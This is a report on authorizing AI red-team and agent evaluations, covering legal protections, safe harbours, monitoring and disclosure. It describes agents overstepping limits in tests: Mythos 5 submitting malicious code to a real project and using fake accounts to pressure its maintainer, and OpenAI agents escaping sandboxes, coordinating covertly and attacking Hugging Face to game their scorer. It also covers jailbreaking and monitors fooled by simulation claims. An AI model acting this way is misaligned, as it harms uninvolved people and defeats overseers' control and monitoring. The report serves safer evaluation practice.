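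The two men sued for wrongful arrest and defamation. On 21 January 2026, more than six years after the arrest, the county and Leonard agreed to pay them $600,000. The Judicial Branch had immunity under state law. Diaz calls the affair a "turf war" between the sheriff and the state courts.

De Mercurio and Wynn say the settlement confirms that their work was authorized. The settlement suggests that the county didn't want to defend the arrest before a jury, but it can't establish who had the power to approve a break-in at the courthouse. Leonard kept insisting that he controls the building and that only he could have authorized the test, according to Reason's *Brickbat* (2026).

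Even if Leonard behaved as badly as the testers say, he had identified a real flaw in the authorization. The county owns the courthouse, and the state courts only use space in it. The courts could invite testers into their own offices, but they couldn't necessarily authorize them to enter the building at midnight. The county should have signed too, as NIST's advice on testing other people's networks had implied since 2008. The letter convinced six officers because it was genuine, but Leonard's objection was about who had issued it.

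The paperwork also left room for the client and the testers to disagree about forced entry. If the Judicial Branch had initialled a line reading "the testers may pick the locks on outer doors between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m.," it would have struggled to say later that it hadn't anticipated this, and it might have checked who owned the buildings.

Diaz says the testers had to keep the job from law enforcement to protect the value of the assessment. The concern is reasonable, because guards who expect a test are likely to be unusually alert. But informing one or two people would have been enough. The county's governing board could have consented in confidence, and Leonard could have known the week of the test without telling his deputies. If his own response was part of the test, the county attorney could have held a sealed copy of the authorization.

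The dispute may have harmed Iowa beyond the settlement. De Mercurio and Wynn say the state later restricted the kind of proactive testing that had exposed the weaknesses in its courthouses.

Split control is at least as common in AI. Suppose a bank builds a customer-service chatbot on Anthropic's Claude and runs it through Amazon's cloud. The bank controls its customers' data and the instructions it gives the model, but it can't waive Anthropic's usage policy or Amazon's rules about attacks on its network. A red team hired by the bank needs permission from all three companies, or proof that the other two already allow this kind of test.

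### A specimen for an AI red team

In this sample authorization, an invented developer, Larkspur, hires an invented evaluator, Redfern, to attack a model hosted by a third company, Halden. A jailbreak prompt is a prompt written to get past a model's safeguards, and a system prompt is a hidden set of instructions for how a model should behave in every conversation.

| Clause | Specimen wording | What a penetration-test form would miss |
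| --- | --- | --- |
| Authority | Larkspur owns the model, and its chief security officer signs for it. Halden, which hosts the model, consents in Annex A. | The model's host, if the form asks only about the client's own network |
| Targets | Redfern may attack Larkspur 3, build 3.0.41, with the system prompt and filters in Annex B. Larkspur will not change these during the test without telling Redfern. Redfern may not attack the public app, customers' data or any other model. | The model version, system prompt and filters, all of which can change while the address stays the same |
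| Methods | Redfern may use jailbreak prompts, up to 50,000 automated queries a day, and fine-tuning of the test copy. It may not deceive staff, attack Halden's network or connect the model to outside systems. | Prompts and fine-tuning as forms of attack |
| Accounts | Larkspur exempts the ten accounts in Annex C from bans. If it suspends one by mistake, it restores it within one working day. It will not penalise the testers' other accounts. | The whole clause |
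| Harmful outputs | Redfern may elicit the kinds of content in Annex D, with up to 1,000 attempts at each. It may not carry out instructions the model produces or seek content that is illegal to create or possess. | The whole clause |
| Data | Redfern encrypts all transcripts and lets only two named people open the most dangerous ones. It deletes them after 90 days but keeps its scores and enough redacted evidence to defend its report. | Test results that are dangerous in themselves |
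| Dates | 09:00 on 1 March to 17:00 on 19 March 2027, UTC. | Nothing |
| Stop conditions | Redfern stops if the test affects a real person or an outside system, exposes a real user's data or uncovers a real intruder. One named manager from each of the three companies must agree in writing before it resumes. | Harm that the model causes without the tester intending it |
| Contacts | Each company names two people who know about the test and will answer the phone day and night. | The host's abuse team, which may notice the attack first |
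| Proof | Each tester holds a signed one-page summary with a reference number that Larkspur and Halden can confirm by phone. | A way for the host to check it |
| Legal promise | Larkspur will not sue the testers or report them to the police for acts that this document allows, or for accidental breaches that they report within 24 hours. | Protection for accidents, in many forms |

The accounts clause matters because a developer's automated systems can shut down a test that its managers have approved. In one academic study of jailbreak prompts, the researchers left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of their main experiment partly because repeated failed attempts got their accounts suspended. The team that signs an authorization is often separate from the team that runs the bans, so the first team should send the second a list of test accounts before testing starts.

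The targets clause addresses a complaint by academics to the US Copyright Office that developers sometimes make undocumented changes to a model during testing. If the developer strengthens a filter halfway through, the evaluator's results are an average across two different systems.

Harmful content needs its own clause because an AI red team usually has to produce more of it than a penetration tester would expect. A penetration tester can prove a weakness with one successful break-in, but a model may refuse a request 98 times in 100 and comply twice, and the client will want to know that rate. Measuring a 2% failure rate to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 750 attempts and produces about 15 harmful answers. A rule that testers must stop at the first success would prevent this measurement, so the specimen sets a number of attempts instead.

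A client cannot authorize an evaluator to commit a crime. For example, American law has no general research exception that would let an evaluator create sexual images of children to test a filter. The evaluator could instead disconnect the image generator and record only whether the filter would have let the request through. Agents that can act on outside systems need further controls, so the specimen authorization forbids connecting the model to such systems.

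### Testing without a contract

Evaluators who test a model as ordinary customers, without a client, have no written authorization. Their only agreement with the developer is its terms of service, which may forbid attempts to break the model's safeguards.

The main federal hacking law in the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA), prohibits accessing a computer without authorization or going beyond the access one has. For years it was unclear whether breaking a website's terms could be a crime under the CFAA. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had used his valid login to look up a licence plate in a police database for money, with no legitimate reason for the search. The Court ruled 6–3 that he hadn't exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to use that database.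 Under the ruling, people exceed their access when they enter files, folders or databases that are off limits to them, but not merely by using permitted ones for a bad purpose.

This probably helps someone who types jailbreak prompts into their own account, since they are misusing a service they are allowed to use. However, the Court left open whether a contract can make an area off limits or only a technical barrier can. A prompt that extracted another customer's files would also look much more like entering a forbidden area.

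Continuing after a ban is riskier. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that the company Power Ventures had accessed Facebook's computers without authorization when it kept accessing them after receiving a cease-and-desist letter. The ruling came before *Van Buren*, but a researcher who has received a similar letter shouldn't assume that opening a new account is safe.

In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting flaws, uses essentially the same definition of such research in its guide *Safe Harbor*. The researcher must access a computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw, must try to avoid harming anyone, and must use the results mainly to make such systems safer. Looking for flaws to extort a system's owner doesn't count.

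The policy is useful but limited. It doesn't stop a company from suing, and a later administration could withdraw it. It also doesn't bind state prosecutors, so it wouldn't have protected De Mercurio and Wynn, who faced state charges.

The word "security" creates a further problem for AI research, because a researcher who checks whether a chatbot discriminates against job applicants or gives dangerous advice to teenagers may not be looking for a security flaw. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a workshop where the lawyer Harley Geiger called for laws that explicitly cover bias, toxicity and other harmful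 outputs, and said that real examples of deterred research would help make the case.

### The 2024 copyright request

The lack of such examples hurt researchers that autumn. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. In the 2024 round, researchers asked for an exemption for research into the trustworthiness of generative AI.

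The Register recommended refusing it, and the Librarian did so. U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) explains that the law probably doesn't cover what the researchers wanted to do:

- A researcher who opens a new account after a ban still enters through the login system with valid credentials, and most district courts have held that this isn't circumvention.
- A researcher who slows down automated queries to stay under a rate limit is complying with it. Switching between internet addresses also appeared to fall outside the law, though the evidence on this was thin.
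- A jailbreak prompt passes through the model's filters just as any other prompt does. The filters don't control access in the legal sense either, because a nearly infinite variety of prompts can get through them.

Breaking into the login system itself could still violate section 1201. The Register also noted that finding conduct to be outside the section did not mean approving it.

Government officials disagreed about the exemption. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises on these exemptions, supported it and argued that using a jailbreak prompt to extract a model's hidden system prompt would count as circumvention. The Register replied that the researchers had offered no specific example of work that section 1201 had stopped. The image company Midjourney had banned one author twice, but he opened two more accounts and finished his project.

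The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomes the reasoning because a researcher threatened under section 1201 can now cite it. Geiger, who co-wrote the post, had asked the Office for this clarification, so he had reason to present it as a success, but the reading seems fair. An exemption might even have backfired, since the Register thought it could imply that any method it left out was illegal. But a recommendation doesn't bind a court, and this one has no bearing on the CFAA. Any exemption from the next round is unlikely to take effect before October 2027. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), supporters' first comments are due on 7 December 2026.

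### The safe-harbour proposal

The Register concluded that developers' control over their own closed systems was the real obstacle for researchers. Shayne Longpre and co-authors had proposed in March 2024 that developers remedy this by adopting safe harbours, which are promises not to act against researchers who test in good faith within stated rules. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reports that a review of seven leading developers found none that offered comprehensive protection.

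The proposal combines a legal safe harbour with a technical one. The legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue researchers who follow the developer's rules for reporting flaws. The technical safe harbour protects their accounts from suspension, or at least gives them a fair way to appeal. The proposal includes both because a promise not to sue doesn't help a researcher who has lost their account, and developers ban people far more readily than they sue them.

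Longpre's talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming* mentions that researchers also fear hurting their chances of working at a company if they upset it. A safe harbour can't do much about that.

Developers worry that bad actors would use these promises to protect themselves. Someone seeking instructions for a weapon could claim to be testing the safeguards, and their prompts might look the same as a researcher's. The Register had a related concern about letting people bypass controls on servers they had no legal right to use. Heavy use of AI models also costs money, which could make it harder for companies to offer free or cheap services.

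The worry is a fairly weak objection to the legal safe harbour. The promise covers only good-faith work, so a developer could still sue someone who used the results to cause harm. Criminals also gain little from the promise, because they don't usually report their findings to the developer.

Attackers could abuse a technical safe harbour much more easily than a legal one, because an account that the developer won't ban gives them unlimited attempts. Longpre and co-authors suggest that independent bodies such as universities could vet researchers in advance. Developers could also still suspend accounts immediately, as long as they give reasons and offer an independent appeal. Vetting takes time and may exclude capable unaffiliated researchers. Relying on appeals instead avoids that problem, but a suspension interrupts the research.

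Vetting can work without being very accurate if few bad actors apply. Suppose 100 genuine researchers and 9,900 other people trigger a developer's ban on jailbreaking. The vetting body approves 90% of the researchers and wrongly approves 1% of everyone else. If all of them apply, it approves 90 researchers and 99 others, so more than half of its approvals are wrong. If only 100 of the others apply, because applicants have to give their real names and describe their work, it approves 90 researchers and one other person. A sensible developer would therefore offer the legal promise to everybody and the protected accounts only to people who have identified themselves.

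### Protection available in 2026

The nearest thing to a common standard is HackerOne's Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, launched in January (HackerOne, 2026). It covers AI research that isn't strictly about security. HackerOne sells testing programmes, so it benefits when more companies run them, but its guidance is fairly demanding. Under it, a company shouldn't decide by itself whether a researcher acted in good faith, and it can't withdraw the protection retroactively.

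The largest developers have kept more control. CyberScoop reported in January that OpenAI selects the members of its red-teaming network and commissions their work, and that some take part for as little as five to ten hours a year. Under its public policy on reporting vulnerabilities, Anthropic expects researchers to do only what is "minimally required" to prove that a vulnerability exists. That standard suits a software bug better than a failure rate that takes 750 attempts to measure.

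| Scheme | Who can use it | What it offers | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HackerOne's AI safe harbour | Good-faith researchers testing a participating company's AI | No legal action, a limited exemption from terms of service, and support if third parties bring claims | Companies must opt in |
| GitHub's bug bounty | Security researchers in the programme | No lawsuit or police report over accidental or good-faith violations, and a limited exemption from site policies | Built around security vulnerabilities |
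| Anthropic's disclosure policy | People looking for vulnerabilities in its systems | Support for publication once the timing is agreed | Allows only the minimum needed as proof |
| OpenAI's red-teaming network | Researchers whom OpenAI selects | Commissioned work | OpenAI decides who tests what |

HackerOne lists Anthropic as a customer, but each customer has to opt in to HackerOne's AI safe harbour separately. A researcher should check for it on the company's programme page before starting, and save a dated copy of the page. Adopting the safe harbour doesn't change which systems are in scope. HackerOne advises researchers to ask about borderline conduct beforehand, and a written answer to a specific question is worth having even from a company with a good policy.

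A safe harbour has the same basic limit as the Judicial Branch's letter, since HackerOne's version covers only AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If a researcher tests one company's model through another company's product, a promise from the first doesn't bind the second. It may also be unclear whom to tell about a flaw. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, raised this problem at the 2024 workshop, noting that a flaw in a model can affect every company that builds on it. GitHub's partial solution is to notify the researcher and get the affected third party to promise not to sue before passing on details of a report. It shares the researcher's name only with their written permission. AI developers could do the same, since they already know which companies build on their models and could get that promise much more easily than an outside researcher.

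## Testing AI agents that can reach outside systems

The specimen authorization for Redfern forbids connecting the model to outside systems because the usual kind of permission works badly for AI agents, which are models that use tools and work through many steps without supervision. A human tester can read the rules of engagement before deciding whether to pick a lock. When an agent is tested, the people who signed the rules don't choose its individual actions, and they may not know which systems it will reach until it has reached them. A test that the client and evaluator fully agreed on can therefore still harm someone with no connection to either of them.

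Evaluators also run the same task many times. Britain's AISI did 122 runs in one test this summer. An agent that leaves its permitted scope in 1% of runs has a 71% chance of doing so at least once in 122 runs.

An agent under test should be able to affect only people who have agreed to the test and systems whose owners have agreed to it. If it affects anyone else, the evaluator should promptly tell them and then the public, even if nothing seems damaged.

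### AISI's test on the open internet

In July 2026 UK AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. It asked agents built on seven models to retrieve a protected piece of data. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute set the test's scope and deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block malicious activity. Nobody told the agents to use the internet only for downloading tools, or not to deceive real people.

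In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) examines the worst case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

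The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. AISI's general security monitoring raised an alert on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour. They told GitHub, which hosted the project, and worked with it to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users the agent had interacted with. AISI also contacted other affected parties. It published its account on 4 August.

AISI admits that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with weaker models and didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough. It had some warning, because it had previously found that every model in one analysis sometimes tried to cheat in cyber evaluations. The task instructions made things worse in some runs by wrongly implying that the agent couldn't succeed without going beyond the intended scope. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

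Clearer instructions would probably have helped, but might not have been enough. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulator with no internet access. They paused it just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, then inserted as many as 16 pieces of evidence into the model's summary of its earlier work, showing that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample they observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The model might follow the same words more reliably in its original instructions, but an evaluator shouldn't rely on that when a stranger's computer is at risk.

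The researchers also questioned the model separately, giving it the same edited summaries. As the evidence mounted, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person, yet it attacked just as often when they let it resume the task. Six of the seven models compared frequently attacked in situations where they had said an attack would cause real harm. Testing an agent's knowledge of the rules therefore can't establish that it is safe to connect to the internet.

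### OpenAI's test and the Hugging Face break-in

In early July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of software-hacking tasks. The company chose the scope of the test itself and relied on sandboxes, or isolated computing environments, to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could communicate through a shared internal service, and a previously unknown flaw in that service allowed them to escape the sandboxes.

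METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible, so they looked for ways to trick the automated scorer. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task but joined anyway.

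Hugging Face stopped the attack before OpenAI understood what was happening. Dubach, summarising Hugging Face's report, dates the first recovered action to 9 July and the entry into Hugging Face's production systems to 11 July. Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. Three days later it promised a technical report without giving a date (Fortune, 2026), and it published the report on 26 August.

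The attack followed several warnings. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an OpenAI team saw models reaching the internet from their sandbox in late May, and that an alert in June didn't stop the evaluation. OpenAI's technical report also describes an outage in early July, after agents compromised the same internal service. The agents also gained access to the systems of third parties other than Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The warnings seem likely to matter to that claim, which no court has decided.

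METR's investigation also couldn't show whether OpenAI should have stopped the agents earlier, because OpenAI limited it to events between 26 June and 13 July. This excluded the warning in May, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI could redact any non-public information and allowed METR to quote only thirty snippets of the agents' raw reasoning. METR says the report notes every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. The report is a good source on what the agents did between those dates.

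### Setting the scope of an agent test

Anthropic describes four similar accidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. According to the instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Together with the two July cases, these incidents suggest adding seven terms to the general contents of an authorization when the test involves an agent.

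| Term | What to require | What went wrong without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network | No live internet by default, and a check of the isolation before each batch of runs | AISI left the internet open on purpose, and Anthropic's partner did so by mistake |
| Targets | Simulated targets with names that no real organisation uses | Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target |
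| Consent | Written consent from the owner of any real system, and from anyone the agent may contact | A maintainer had to deal with malicious code and fake accounts |
| Accounts and spending | Only accounts that the evaluator has created, and no means of payment | In one of the partner's tests, Mythos 5 looked for money to pay for setting up an account |
| Monitoring | An automated monitor that can block actions, and a named person on call who can end the test | AISI didn't notice the activity for up to three days |
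| Stop command | A rehearsal before the test, and a procedure for closing accounts and removing files afterwards | Later agents in AISI's test reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind |
| Notice to outsiders | Permission for the evaluator to warn affected people without asking its client | OpenAI discovered its role only by contacting the victim |

Consent is harder to obtain on a public platform than at a courthouse. GitHub could consent to a test of its own systems, but not on behalf of a maintainer whom an agent tries to deceive or everyone who might install the project's software. An evaluator that can't identify those people in advance should assume it doesn't have their consent.

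An isolated test also needs a task that the agent can solve. AISI and OpenAI both gave some agents tasks that were impossible or looked impossible, and this seems to have pushed the agents towards forbidden routes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks the company's partners to confirm before a run that the task is solvable. It also asks them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and to avoid claims such as "You do not have internet access". If such a claim is false, the agent may take it as evidence that the systems it can reach are part of the simulation.

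Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, sees missing monitoring as the failure common to the summer's incidents. "You just don't test without monitoring," he said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Monitoring is the right minimum, but OpenAI's June alert didn't stop its evaluation, so whoever receives an alert needs the authority to end the test.

People can't watch everything the agents do. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each took about 10 to 34 hours of active work. If runs averaged 20 hours, a batch the size of AISI's would produce 2,440 hours of activity, which would take one person 61 working weeks to watch. An automated monitor therefore has to block suspicious actions first and then alert someone.

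The monitor shouldn't rely on the agent's own explanation. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event. It would have missed Mythos 5's attack in the partner-built test because it accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in tests. However, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. Tracking network traffic helps because a connection to a forbidden address is a violation whatever the agent's reasons. Unusual traffic alerted AISI in July.

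### What isolation costs

The main drawback of isolation is that an artificial setting may increase evaluation awareness, which had already made Apollo's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 ineffective. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replay experiments because it was too aware of being in a simulation. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in those experiments, but the researchers think this may be partly because it suspected they were testing its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend).

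XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognized the test. Anthropic would naturally prefer the first explanation, but its own simulated experiments don't settle the question. In a recreation of one of the partner-built tests, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of runs, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. The two newer models took these actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world.

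Recognising a simulation could bias the results in either direction. An agent may attack more freely because it thinks its victims are fictional, or hold back because it suspects its conduct is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model says it is in a simulation. This seems right, since Mythos 5 said this even when the people involved were real.

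The Mythos 5 case also weakens the argument for live tests. The model described its targets as simulated even though it was using the real internet, so running a test live doesn't ensure that an agent will treat its surroundings as real.

Evaluators can still learn a lot from simulations. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, UK AISI tested whether the model would make unsanctioned attacks during a cyber evaluation in which another AI model simulated every system and response. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models. AISI learned about the same kind of behaviour as in the July incident without putting anyone outside the test at risk.

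Narrow live tests can still be justified, because a simulator reproduces only what its designers thought of, and real software and people may respond in ways they do not predict. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, told Scientific American that AISI's experiment was "good science and reasonable practice", though he thought purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start. His defence is strongest for realistic testing in general. AISI said it gave agents internet access so they could download tools, but a local store of approved software could have met most of that need. Evaluators would still need to test whether agents could escape through the store, as OpenAI discovered.

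### Choosing between a simulation and a live test

Suppose Larkspur, the developer in the specimen authorization, has a new agent and asks Redfern whether it would attack an unrelated software project to solve a hacking task. Redfern could run the agent 20 times on the open internet, run it in a simulator, or build a small live test with consenting people.

If the agent behaves as Mythos 5 did in AISI's test, it will leave its scope in about 21% of runs. In 20 runs on the open internet, Redfern should expect about four that affect outsiders, and there is a 99% chance of at least one. A monitor that stops 95% of those runs in time would still leave a 19% chance of affecting someone who never agreed to the test, assuming the agent can't learn to avoid the monitor.

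In return, Redfern would get only a rough estimate. If the agent tries to attack in four of the 20 runs, the true rate could be from about 6% to 44%. The open test would show how the agent chooses among real strangers, but Larkspur doesn't need to know that to decide whether to fix the model.

Redfern should therefore start with several hundred simulated runs. If the agent attacks in a fifth of them, Larkspur already has a serious problem to fix, and a live test would add little. If it never attacks but often mentions being in a simulation, a live test is more valuable because the simulated results are hard to trust.

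For that test, Redfern could set up a private server with a working software project and ask three people to maintain it for a week. They would know that an agent might try to deceive them, but not when or how. The agent could reach only the server and a store of approved tools. Redfern would give it two labelled accounts and no money, and staff would rehearse the stop command beforehand. The agent might still realize it was being tested, but real people would respond to it, and nobody outside the test would receive its code.

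A limited connection to the public internet would be justified only if this test left an important question open. Redfern might then let the agent read a short list of websites whose owners had agreed, while blocking it from posting, sending messages or creating accounts. If Larkspur wanted to see what the agent would do without these limits, Redfern should refuse, because even if it monitored the agent closely, the people the agent might reach would not have consented.

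### How the rules changed after July

All three organisations have since moved towards isolation. AISI made its changes with support from the National Cyber Security Centre before it resumed most of its evaluations. Its staff must now justify any internet access, which used to be the default for cyber tests. AISI is also adding checks that each task can be solved by the intended route.

Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and resumed them after asking every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to common practices. These include an isolated sandbox, live monitoring and a statement of scope in every prompt. Before a run, partners should also have the model try to escape from its sandbox under close supervision, ideally with a second sandbox around the first. Anthropic applies the same practices internally, and admits that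 its earlier security work had overlooked evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all".

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes a move to offline environments for training and evaluating frontier models. OpenAI then tested these environments by having its strongest models look for ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate across tasks that were supposed to be isolated. The models had some success. Isolation therefore needs repeated testing, particularly as models improve.

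Anthropic's rules could make evaluators less independent. If an evaluator needs internet access to test an unreleased model, Anthropic will work with it to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop runs that go out of scope. That is a reasonable safety check, especially after an evaluation partner's mistake left four Anthropic models online. But it also gives Anthropic a say in which tests of its models can happen, and Anthropic could cite safety to block a test that might embarrass it. Any such refusal, and the reason for it, belongs on the evaluator's published list of requests the developer turned down.

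### Reporting accidents the evaluator caused

An evaluator that causes an accident usually knows about it before anyone else, and has good reason to keep quiet because it could lose clients or face a lawsuit. But the people affected may have no other way to find out, so every agreement to test agents should require the evaluator to report accidents.

AISI's response in July shows the duty is workable. It told the people affected and published a detailed account, including its own mistakes, within a week. It also searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Hobbhahn thinks disclosure was the right decision. But AISI is a government body that doesn't depend on fees from developers, so a small private evaluator would find this harder.

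Evaluators should have to report whenever an agent reaches a person or system outside its scope, even if it causes no harm. In the AISI case, AISI found no harm, but the maintainer still needed to know that the people pressing him were fake, and GitHub needed to find what the agent had left behind. Attempts that the monitor blocks can be reported to the developer and added to a shared record that omits names.

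A duty to report incidents is of little use unless evaluators must also keep their logs and search them after every test. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and it found three incidents in roughly 141,000 transcripts, which it reported on 30 July. In August it found a fourth, from January, in transcripts that the first search had missed. Anthropic has notified everyone affected, but the warning about the fourth incident came at least six months after it happened.

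Anthropic also had to correct its first explanation. It had described the incidents as closer to operational failures and suggested that Claude attacked because it believed the targets were part of a simulation. After further experiments, it concluded the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. Anthropic now says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements. The first notice should still go out promptly, but it should state when the agent acted, what it reached and how to check for damage, and leave the causes for later.

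Voluntary reporting by developers has a worse record. OpenAI did not disclose its agents' earlier takeover of a German programming wiki until researchers found out. If an outside evaluator learns of such an accident during its work, an ordinary NDA could stop it from warning the people affected. The contract should let either party warn them without the other's consent. The warning needn't name an unreleased model or describe how the agent got in, so it should rarely expose anything the developer has a legitimate reason to protect.

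One objection is that a strict duty would discourage people from looking for accidents. METR had a related concern during its OpenAI investigation, that its work might make developers less willing to invite outside researchers after serious incidents. It says this concern affected some judgment calls in drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. People do fear punishment, but treating every unreported accident more severely than a reported one would reduce the incentive to hide accidents.

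In the United States, pilots who report an unintentional violation to a NASA-run system within ten days can generally avoid a fine or suspension, although crimes and accidents don't qualify. A developer could similarly promise not to end an engagement or withhold payment because an evaluator promptly reported an honest mistake. The developer couldn't waive the rights of people affected by the mistake, who should remain free to sue.

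The evaluator shouldn't be the only one to investigate its own accident, because it may be inclined to blame the model, just as the developer may be inclined to blame the test. AISI and Anthropic each acknowledged their own faults and published separate analyses. AISI is also giving METR access to the transcripts for an independent review. Anthropic's agreement with METR over the partner-built tests runs for eight weeks initially, can be extended if both agree, and covers transcripts from outside the incident period. METR's researchers spent six days on site at OpenAI.

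Six days may be enough to establish what the agents did. But METR also wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would work. It told The Decoder that a full investigation could take weeks or months. An agreement to test agents should name an outside investigator in advance and guarantee access to logs from before and during any accident. Otherwise, an organisation that missed the warnings can leave them out of the investigation.

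## Reporting flaws to developers and setting a publication deadline

People whose systems an agent has attacked need to know straight away. If an evaluator finds a flaw before anyone has exploited it, the public announcement can usually wait, because the developer needs time to fix the flaw and announcing it immediately would tell attackers as well as users. But the developer has little reason to hurry if it can keep the flaw secret indefinitely.

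The usual compromise in computer security is coordinated disclosure. The finder reports a flaw privately to those who can fix it, then publishes once the flaw is fixed or a deadline passes. A reasonable rule for evaluators is to set the publication date in the first report and keep to it even if the flaw hasn't been fixed, unless a short extension would clearly protect people.

### The steps of a coordinated disclosure

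For ordinary software, the process usually goes like this:

1. The finder reproduces the flaw from a clean start and records the software version, the settings and the exact steps.
2. The finder sends this privately to the vendor, the company or project that maintains the software, and proposes a publication date.
3. The vendor acknowledges the report within a few days and tries to reproduce the flaw itself.
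4. The two sides agree on a date. If the vendor doesn't answer, the finder can ask a neutral coordinator to step in.
5. The vendor writes a fix, and the finder checks that it works.
6. They publish the fix and a description of the flaw together, usually with a CVE identifier, a catalogue number that lets everyone refer to the same flaw.

The first step matters more than it used to because AI has made plausible reports easy to produce. PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, relies on a small group of volunteers and contractors to handle its reports. Daubois (2026) explains in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that the group doesn't give a verdict until someone has read the report and tried to reproduce the problem. Between July and October, the team published 15 CVEs and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to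 reproduce, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). A finder who skips the first step takes up time the vendor could have spent on a real flaw.

Vendors and finders also tend not to check fixes. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that PHP's November updates had to repair an incomplete fix from October.

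### From full disclosure to 90 days

In the early 1990s, people who found flaws mostly told the vendor or CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, and waited. Some flaws stayed secret and unrepaired for a long time, so some researchers began publishing full details immediately on mailing lists such as Bugtraq, which started in 1993. They argued that attackers probably knew about the flaws already and that only embarrassment would make vendors act. Vendors replied that publication informed many attackers who had not known about the flaws. In 2001 Scott Culp of Microsoft called the practice "information anarchy", pointing to worms such as Code Red that had exploited publicised flaws.

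Under a compromise it adopted in October 2000, CERT/CC would publish flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor had a patch. It could move the date if attacks had begun or the repair was unusually hard.

When Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, began in 2014, it gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. In January 2015 it published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft was due to release the patch, and Microsoft complained publicly. The next month Project Zero added a grace period of up to 14 days for vendors with a patch already scheduled. It gives vendors only seven days if attackers are already using a flaw.

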